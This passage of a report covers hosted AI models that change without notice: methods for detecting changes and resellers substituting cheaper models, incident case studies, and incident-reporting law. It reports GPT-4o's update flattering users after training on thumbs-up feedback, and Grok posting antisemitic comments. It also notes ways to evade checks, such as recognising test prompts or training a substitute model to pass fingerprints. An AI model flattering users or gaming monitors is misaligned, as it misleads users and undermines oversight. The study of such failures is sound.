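The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in their overall accuracy may be small, but the difference in cost is very large. Log-probability tracking was also much better at detecting small changes. It could reliably detect the removal of one weight in about 1,000, whereas the algebra questions were reliable only when one in 16 was removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. Log-probability tracking often detected a single step of further training, though all three methods had trouble detecting LoRA training, which changes a model much less per step.

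The main drawback is that many APIs do not report log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach did so. (An endpoint here is one model as served by one provider.)

### How often hosted models change

Chauvin and colleagues then followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months, sending each one "x" every hour. A test with the usual 5 per cent threshold would have given about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint, so they used a stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the previous 24 and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

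They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. This probably underestimates the rate of all changes, because the rule ignores small ones. It also includes some double counting, since two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model.

Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly served closed models, had three changes in 11.3 years of observation. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Open-weight models may change more often because many companies can host the same model, so they compete on price and have more reason to adjust the precision or the serving software.

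The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. The 37 shifts in the numbers probably reflect real changes, but no provider has confirmed any of them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that works without log probabilities. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero, so the model should always give its most probable token. For some prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the calculation decide between them. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. To find such prompts, the researchers send random short inputs three times each and keep those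 that produce different answers. They record 50 replies to each of five of these prompts, and later compare them with three new replies to each.

In laboratory tests this method reached an accuracy of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best text-only rival, a version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.88 for $67. The researchers also searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one suitable prompt on 78 per cent of them. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection daily for 23 days and found eight changes.

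That is a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier figure. The difference does not show that changes have become more common, because the two studies used different endpoints and rules, and eight changes is a small sample. One of the eight has independent confirmation in the changelog of the host, Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. This change was public, but a customer who did not read the changelog would have seen only the old name.

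### What providers disclose

Log-probability tracking can detect a change but cannot show whether the provider announced it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied disclosure in *Silent Updates*. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models, and used a set of four criteria for seven hosts of other companies' models.

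The nine companies scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Six of the seven hosts met three of their four criteria, but only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it ran each model.

Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they reach through the API is the one the company tested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which of the API's dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced the results. This is like publishing a drug's test results without the lot number. Anthropic comes closest because it names the exact snapshot it tested, but customers still have to take its word that they are using that snapshot.

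A hosted model may change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months and recorded all of them in its release notes. Eight of the nine companies publish a changelog, but at most four use it to record changes in how existing versions behave.

Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so different contents get different codes. In principle, this is more informative than a drug's lot number, which a manufacturer can print on a vial regardless of what is inside. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies.

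Outsiders who want to check for themselves may also face legal obstacles. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, explicitly or through broader bans on using the service to compete with them. Cohere had the second-highest number of points, yet its terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking.

A single rater assigned the Scorecard's scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently. The ratings rely on public documents and ordinary API access, and Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, which may have lowered the company's score. The finding that no company lets outsiders match its served model to its safety evaluation is more reliable than the total scores, because a single counterexample would have disproved it and the researchers looked for one. The Scorecard also does not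 measure how often models change, so a company could score well and still change its models every week.

### Cheaper models sold under better names

The nearest AI parallel to the heparin fraud is a reseller that charges for one model and serves a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a lower-precision copy and a model from another company. The incentive can be as large as it was for heparin, when crude heparin cost 100 times as much as OSCS. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists published prices of $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.15 for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, a ratio of about 130 to one.

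Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints across three popular services with a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers to prepared questions with those of known models and picks the closest match. Eleven endpoints, or 45.83 per cent, matched a different model from the one advertised. In a controlled trial, the check wrongly failed only 3 per cent of honest endpoints, so such errors would explain about one of the eleven.

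Some of the mismatches look like fraud. Two sellers' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Others are harder to explain as fraud. One seller's GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5. A seller would not normally profit by supplying a better model than the customer paid for, so these mismatches may be errors in the check or in the seller's routing.

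The fingerprints also did not predict how well the models performed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of medical exam questions correctly through the official API but about 37 per cent through each of the three sellers. Yet the fingerprint check identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash all three times. The sellers may have been running the right model with the wrong settings, or the check may have missed a substitution.

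In another case, one seller's GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model and the likely substitute. When tested directly, Qwen scored 42.93 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 44.61 per cent for the real GPT-4o-mini. On competition mathematics, it scored 3.33 per cent, compared with 14.44 per cent. A customer who used only the science questions would probably have accepted the substitute, much as manufacturers who used only the clotting test accepted OSCS.

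A second investigation, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence of a profit motive. It tests a model by requesting obscure numbers at the edge of what the model knows, including some for which it consistently gives the same wrong answer. Another model is unlikely to make the same mistakes. In controlled tests, the method detected all 155 cases in which a model was replaced with another from the same or a lower price tier, and it raised no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints.

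The researchers then tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms. Seven gave answers inconsistent with the official model, though two of these were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were versions of Claude, which were among the most expensive models tested. Seven platforms also sold the same two Claude models at a low price and a higher one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the cheap version failed on five platforms and the expensive version on one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cheap version failed on two and the expensive version on one. This pattern would fit sellers saving money on the customers who paid least, but seven platforms is a small sample, and Fang and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take independent evidence.

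A seller can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, as the heparin adulterators mixed OSCS into genuine material. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests for substitution by prompting a model for random numbers or strings, because each model tends to favour different ones. When 30 per cent of requests went to a substitute, the method detected it in 85 per cent of trials on average, and it wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 1.7 per cent. These figures apply only to pairs of models that the method could distinguish well enough to begin with.

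The same paper cites research in which a weaker model, after extra training, imitated a better one well enough to pass fingerprint checks. A determined seller could therefore choose a substitute because it would pass the test, as whoever chose OSCS may have done.

Cost is no longer a good reason to skip checking hosted models for undisclosed changes. Miao and colleagues' audit uses 250 simple multiple-choice requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced, but they have tried it only in controlled conditions, not on real resellers.

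### Interpreting a detected change

None of these methods can show whether a change is harmful. S measures how far the probabilities moved, so a routine software upgrade, a safety improvement and a new backdoor could all give the same value.

These tests also give little information about the cause of a difference. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found differences in 14, which they attribute to numerical precision and low-level software. A customer who treated every difference as fraud would accuse many honest hosts. Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings could make an endpoint fail their test even when the model was the same.

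A third limit is that tracking cannot detect a change made before the first measurement. This limit also affected the background rate for heparin reactions. The rule in the field study could also miss a very gradual change, because it compares each day only with the day before.

If a model's weights are public, a customer can run them and compare the results with a host's. Gao and colleagues did this for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints differed from the original. With a closed model, the only reference is the provider's own API. Comparing outputs with that API's can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a change the provider made before anyone collected a reference.

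A provider could also evade tracking by recognising the test prompts and returning stored answers. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because inconsistencies might appear elsewhere and discovery would damage the provider's reputation. Providers can also make the checks more expensive without meaning to. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter.

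### Re-running fixed test cases

A customer who wants to know whether a change matters can keep a set of test cases from its own work and run them regularly. A company that generates invoices, for example, can check that the totals are right and that its software can still read the output. Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping the cases by risk, with a separate pass mark for each group, so that the customer notices a failure in something important even if the average score improves. They tried 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed reliable across the models, but tasks that required a strict output format often failed.

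Chishti and colleagues also saw a possible undisclosed change. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next, while the newer Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days. They suggest that the provider had changed its infrastructure. The evidence is weak, because they ran each prompt only three to five times. A model that fails a test one time in five will still pass five times in a row about a third of the time, so a pass followed by a failure can easily be chance. Frequent tracking could show whether the model's probabilities had also shifted between the two days.

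Comparisons over longer periods need similar care. One study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. Chishti and colleagues describe this as happening without a version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions. The study is therefore good evidence that an update can break a customer's product, but not that the update was undisclosed.

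Fixed cases also cover only the problems that someone thought to include. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses this limit for AI models that grade clinical notes. Old cases can reveal that a known failure has returned, but they cannot show whether the grader is reliable on a hospital's current patients. The article recommends that clinicians also review a random sample of recent cases, including those the AI passed.

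Many companies use AI graders for their own tests because people don't have time to read thousands of answers, but these graders miss some kinds of error. In research that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, they were little better than chance at noticing that a fact had been removed from a clinical note, though they were good at spotting additions. The grader may also be a hosted model, so if scores fall, the company has to work out whether its product or its grader has changed. One way is to keep a set of old answers that people have already marked and have the AI grade them again. Since the answers are the same, a clear shift in the grader's marks suggests that the grader has changed.

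## AI incidents that followed an upstream change

In most well-documented AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, user complaints revealed the change before any automated check did. The fullest accounts come from the companies responsible. Several of these companies had changed their own products, so the change was upstream only for the people and businesses that relied on those products.

### OpenAI's flattering update

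On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fairly openly how this version came to be released.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. In experiments, Clarke and colleagues similarly found that training data that seemed harmless alone had a bad effect when combined.

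The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks. A model that had learned to please people would likely do well in such a trial, much as OSCS did well in a test of clotting.

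OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. The problem was clear by Sunday, so staff changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

The company knew what it had released and still had the old version, so it did not have to search for the cause. But restoring that version reversed all the changes at once, so the rollback could not show which one was responsible. The St. Louis dialysis unit had the same problem.

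### Two sets of faults in Claude

Anthropic took much longer to find the faults that affected its Claude models in August 2025. On 5 August a routing error began sending about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August a routine change to how the servers shared work made the routing error worse, and it peaked two days later at 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

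The third fault involved a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's chips. Claude chooses each token it writes from among the most probable ones, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them. The compiler fault sometimes made this method discard the most probable token. Engineers had installed a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it had been hiding the fault. They removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

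Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, a 500-question test on the same servers would have had about four questions misrouted, and Claude might have answered those correctly anyway. Users were better placed to notice because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too, so a user could get a run of poor answers. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

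The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that developers were posting examples on Reddit, X and YouTube by late August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change it had made to its servers that day. The complaints also seemed to contradict each other, because the three faults produced different symptoms. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the details they needed. The FDA had a similar problem when heparin reports omitted the lot number.

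Comparing complaints across services might have helped. Customers can also use Claude through Amazon and Google. The routing error affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither service. These customers could have served as controls, like the dialysis clinics that did not use Baxter's heparin. A much lower complaint rate among them would have pointed to Anthropic's own servers. But Anthropic would have needed to know which service each complaint was about, and users may not mention this in a Reddit post.

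Anthropic deployed its first fixes between 2 and 4 September. In its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), it listed two problems as resolved on 9 September and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. Three days later it added that one of the two had also affected another model, Opus 3. It finished correcting the routing on 18 September.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. His criticism seems fair for the compiler fault, but unit tests would probably not have caught a routing error that depended on how the whole system was configured.

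In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a second set of problems to three changes, the first two of which overlapped. The problems affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Fault that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
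| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The lower effort setting is the change that users complained about, according to Fortune. Anthropic's tests had correctly predicted slightly worse answers and much shorter waits, but the company misjudged what users wanted. It had explained the change in a notice inside the product, which weakens the accusation of secrecy, at least for this change.

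The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every later step too, and Claude gradually lost the record of why it was doing things. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce, and some staff were using a different build from the public one. Similarly, the Chinese laboratory that found no OSCS in a suspect lot had tested a different sample.

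The company had tested the instruction to write shorter answers internally for weeks. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3 per cent drop. In this case the company found the cause through its own tests, but it was running them because users had complained.

Anthropic also asked two of its models to review the code that contained the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but a test on one known bug gives little evidence of how many other bugs such a review would miss or how often it would raise false alarms.

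### Grok's altered instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process.

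This behaviour was obvious to users. It stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining it. The company then promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Less than two months later, on the night of 7 July, an update to what xAI called "an upstream code path" gave Grok disused instructions, and the chatbot posted antisemitic comments. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched Grok off. If the monitoring team was working by then, it did not stop the posts quickly. Publishing the system prompt may not have helped much either, because the old instructions came through other code.

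xAI said that it had observed the unwanted responses on the morning of 8 July. In an earlier statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), it gave credit to "the millions of users on X". Both may be true. It is less clear what tests the update had passed. Lawmakers asked xAI which safety checks it completed before releasing updates, and whether any of them covered antisemitism, in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran with altered instructions.

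### A tampered software package

The attack on LiteLLM on 24 March 2026 is closer to the heparin fraud, because someone deliberately introduced harmful material through a supplier's supplier. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying which version to use. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that attackers had apparently compromised Trivy and used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM releases. They then uploaded two tampered versions directly to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages.

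An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch discovered the attack by accident. A plugin on the engineer's laptop depended on LiteLLM and automatically fetched the tampered version. The malicious code was supposed to collect passwords and keys, but a bug made it launch copies of itself until the machine froze. According to FutureSearch (2026), the engineer had to restart the laptop 17 minutes after the attackers uploaded that version. The company investigated with Claude Code and alerted PyPI. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) notes that the crash was a mistake by the attackers. The makers of OSCS presumably did not intend its side effects either. Without the crash, the engineer would have had much less reason to look.

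Accounts differ on how long the tampered versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says two hours and 32 minutes, with the first of 13 user reports arriving after an hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads, which over 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, well above LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute. Over two hours and 32 minutes, it would be about 780 a minute, which makes sense if roughly half of users automatically take the newest version.

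Users who had specified an older version were safe. LiteLLM and PyPI deleted the two bad releases. LiteLLM also paused new releases and compared earlier packages with the original source code, a kind of identity test that heparin lacked in 2007. Deleting the bad releases did not recover stolen passwords, so anyone who had installed one had to replace every credential on the machine.

PyPI now recommends a "cooldown", in which users wait before installing a new release, for example for three days. This would have protected them from LiteLLM's tampered versions. A cooldown only works if somebody else finds the problem during the wait, and it can delay urgent security fixes unless users make exceptions for them.

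### A contaminated image dataset

Withdrawing training data is harder than withdrawing a software package. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding links to child sexual abuse material in the dataset, partly by matching images against databases of known abuse images. Outside checks confirmed more than 1,000 of these links. LAION had screened the dataset with automated filters before releasing it.

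LAION took the dataset offline and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version. This did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models already trained on the data. Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it that month, and people who had a copy could keep using it. Removing an image's influence from a trained model is harder than taking a recalled vial off a hospital shelf. The surest remedy is to train a new model without the image, which is expensive.

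### Who noticed, and how quickly

| Incident | Source of the change | Checks passed | Noticed by | Time until removal or first fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI | Standard tests, user trial | OpenAI, from usage data and user feedback | About 5 days |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone acting without xAI's authorisation | None; bypassed review | Users | Hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI | Not known | Users and xAI | 16 hours |
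| Claude models, August 2025 | Anthropic; one fault lay in a compiler | Benchmarks, safety tests | Users | About 30 days for the routing error |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Anthropic | Internal tests; code review for the deletion bug | Users | 4 to 34 days |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Attackers, through a supplier's tool | None; bypassed LiteLLM's release process | A user | About 2.5 hours |
| LAION-5B, December 2023 | The dataset's publisher | Automated filters | Outside researchers | About 21 months |

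None of these companies discovered its problem through automated tests alone. How quickly they recognized it seems to have depended mostly on how strange the result looked. A frozen laptop or a chatbot posting antisemitic comments attracted attention within hours, while a modest decline in the quality of Claude's code took weeks to confirm. The heparin reactions also attracted attention because they were sudden.

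In five of the seven cases, the change came from inside the company that ran the product, so the company could check its own records and go back to an earlier version. A business that used Claude through the API in August 2025 could do neither. Chishti and colleagues point out that such a customer cannot tell whether different answers come from new weights, a revised safety policy, a serving fault or ordinary randomness.

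### Why published cases cannot give a rate

Published cases tend to be ones that users noticed, so the table is not evidence that users detect faults better than tests do. When a test catches a fault before release, there is usually no incident to report. Companies also have more reason to write a detailed public explanation when customers are already angry.

Calculating a failure rate would require the number of harmful changes and the total number of changes, and neither is public. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model a year earlier. One well-known failure in five updates does not establish a failure rate of 20 per cent, because the other updates may have had unwanted effects that nobody traced to them, and the five do not include smaller changes or changes to other models.

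The times in the table also probably understate how long silent changes generally go unnoticed, because faults that nobody has found yet have no end date and cannot be included. The missing faults are most likely those that cause small or delayed harm, or harm with a more obvious explanation. The hospital in Rio de Janeiro found OSCS in its heparin by chemical analysis although none of its patients had reacted, so a count based on patients' reactions would miss it.

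## AI incident reporting and legal duties

Companies publish detailed accounts of only a few AI faults. To find a pattern like the heparin cluster among the others, someone would have to collect and compare reports of harm from many places, as the CDC did with reports from dialysis clinics. Most AI products have no system for doing this. Medical devices are the main exception, because the FDA's database of device reports also covers devices that use AI.

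### The FDA's device database

A manufacturer must tell the FDA when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and when a malfunction would probably do so if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of these reports for AI devices. The FDA had authorised about 950 such devices by August 2024. The study's final dataset covered 823 of them and contained 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

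Two products accounted for 63 per cent of the reports: a machine that identifies microbes in patients' samples (319) and a blood-glucose monitor (275). The researchers write that fewer than five devices account for over 98 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with their table, where the four most-reported product categories account for 82 per cent. By either figure, a few products account for most of the reports.

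This does not show that the two products are unusually dangerous. The database does not record how often people use a device, so nobody can turn the counts into rates, and Babic and colleagues suggest that these manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. A lack of reports is equally hard to interpret. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 AI devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. For 22 of these, they found no report in the FDA's database and no European safety notice. Their search by product name may have missed some, but someone watching these sources would probably have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

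The existing reports often lack basic facts. None of the 943 included the location of the event. The date was missing from 32 per cent, compared with 22 per cent of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. Missing dates would make a cluster much harder to find, because the rise in heparin reports is visible only when the reports are sorted by month.

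It is also hard to tell whether the AI caused the harm. Only two of the reports recorded deaths. Both were of glucose-monitor users, and the text of each report indicated that the device had not caused the death. Another report described a heart scan that wrongly came back negative. The manufacturer found that a human analyst had made the mistake, but the database still lists the event as an injury.

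Some faults do not show up in any single case, so better forms would not catch them. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. One in five such patients should be healthy, so this is not a malfunction. If the device gives the same figure to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but a doctor who saw only one of those patients would have had no reason to report it.

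An upstream change can cause a fault in an AI system that individual cases don't reveal. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrospective study of an AI system that reads mammograms. A software update to the X-ray equipment altered the images slightly, and the AI system, which had not changed, called back three times as many women for further tests. Screening programmes routinely call back some healthy women, so each case would have looked normal, and the problem was visible only in the callback rate.

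Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter if they have significantly updated a device's training data or changed the conditions in which people use it. Investigators could then check whether a rise in reports followed a change. This would help with changes the manufacturer makes or knows about, but not with changes its suppliers make without telling it.

### Public databases and individual reports

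Outside medicine, the best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, and the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor uses software to find incidents in news stories. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell consider these counts severe underestimates. The increase is hard to interpret because it could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more press coverage.

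These databases could not have detected a cluster like the heparin one early, because a single dialysis patient's drop in blood pressure does not make the news, and neither does a single bad answer from a chatbot. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) adds that many entries do not describe a fault in a particular system. One, for example, is about police in New Orleans using facial-recognition software that the city had banned.

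Dai and colleagues propose a different kind of system, in which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a bad experience with it. An administrator decides in advance what pattern of reports would lead to action, then combines the reports over time. The administrator could be the company that runs the product, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. The researchers know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, but the American system for reporting reactions to vaccines works similarly.

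Analysts compare the number of vaccine reports for each reaction with that reaction's background rate. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in their own patients, and later analysis of the reports showed that the risk was mainly to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have learned this sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start.

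Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely, however. If an analyst tests the reports every month, and each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. Sequential tests use stricter thresholds to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at a chosen level, however often the analyst looks. Some of the same researchers have designed such a test for a bank's lending software, to detect whether one group of applicants reports harm disproportionately often.

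Collecting reports achieves little if nobody combines them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from them. Similarly, the reports dialysis suppliers had received were of little use until the CDC asked for cases.

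### The missing lot number

Few of the heparin death reports included a lot number, and AI reports have a similar gap. The FDA's form for device reports has spaces for a model, serial or lot number, but these identify the finished device, not the base model or training data inside it. The public incident databases rely largely on published accounts, which rarely mention a model snapshot. Dai and colleagues suggest recording details such as the chat transcript, the time, and the reporter's comments and demographic details. Their examples do not include the snapshot or any supplier's component.

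A company that runs its own reporting system might need only the time of an incident, since it can look up which model snapshot it was serving then. But the time would not have been enough during Anthropic's routing error, when simultaneous requests went to differently configured servers. An outside body would have more difficulty because it would often know only the model's name. The simplest solution is probably for the product to attach the snapshot and server configuration to each report automatically, so users don't have to know them.

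### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest reporting duties, but most of those for high-risk systems do not seem to apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 73, as adopted in 2024, the provider must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

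The duty to report depends on the provider finding a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This requires more evidence of causation than American adverse-event reports do. A similar rule for heparin might not have produced a report in November 2007, when hospital staff still blamed the sterilising chemical.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they will apply to uses like hiring and lending from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products with their own safety laws from 2 August 2028. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* states that Articles 72 and 73 have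 applied to some of those products since August 2026. If so, some providers already have to report incidents, years before the main safety requirements for their systems apply.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. It does not specifically require suppliers to announce changes, so whether a provider learns of a new version of its base model depends largely on the terms it negotiated. Many free, open-source components are exempt from the written-agreement requirement.

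Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Model providers must keep their technical documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build on the model. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay".

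The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The report must identify the model involved and analyse the root cause, but the code does not explicitly require the snapshot. The code also gives companies 14 days to answer a customer's request for information, which helps only customers who already suspect that something has changed.

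It isn't clear how many incidents these rules will reveal. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, but might not require reports of similar incidents in future. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

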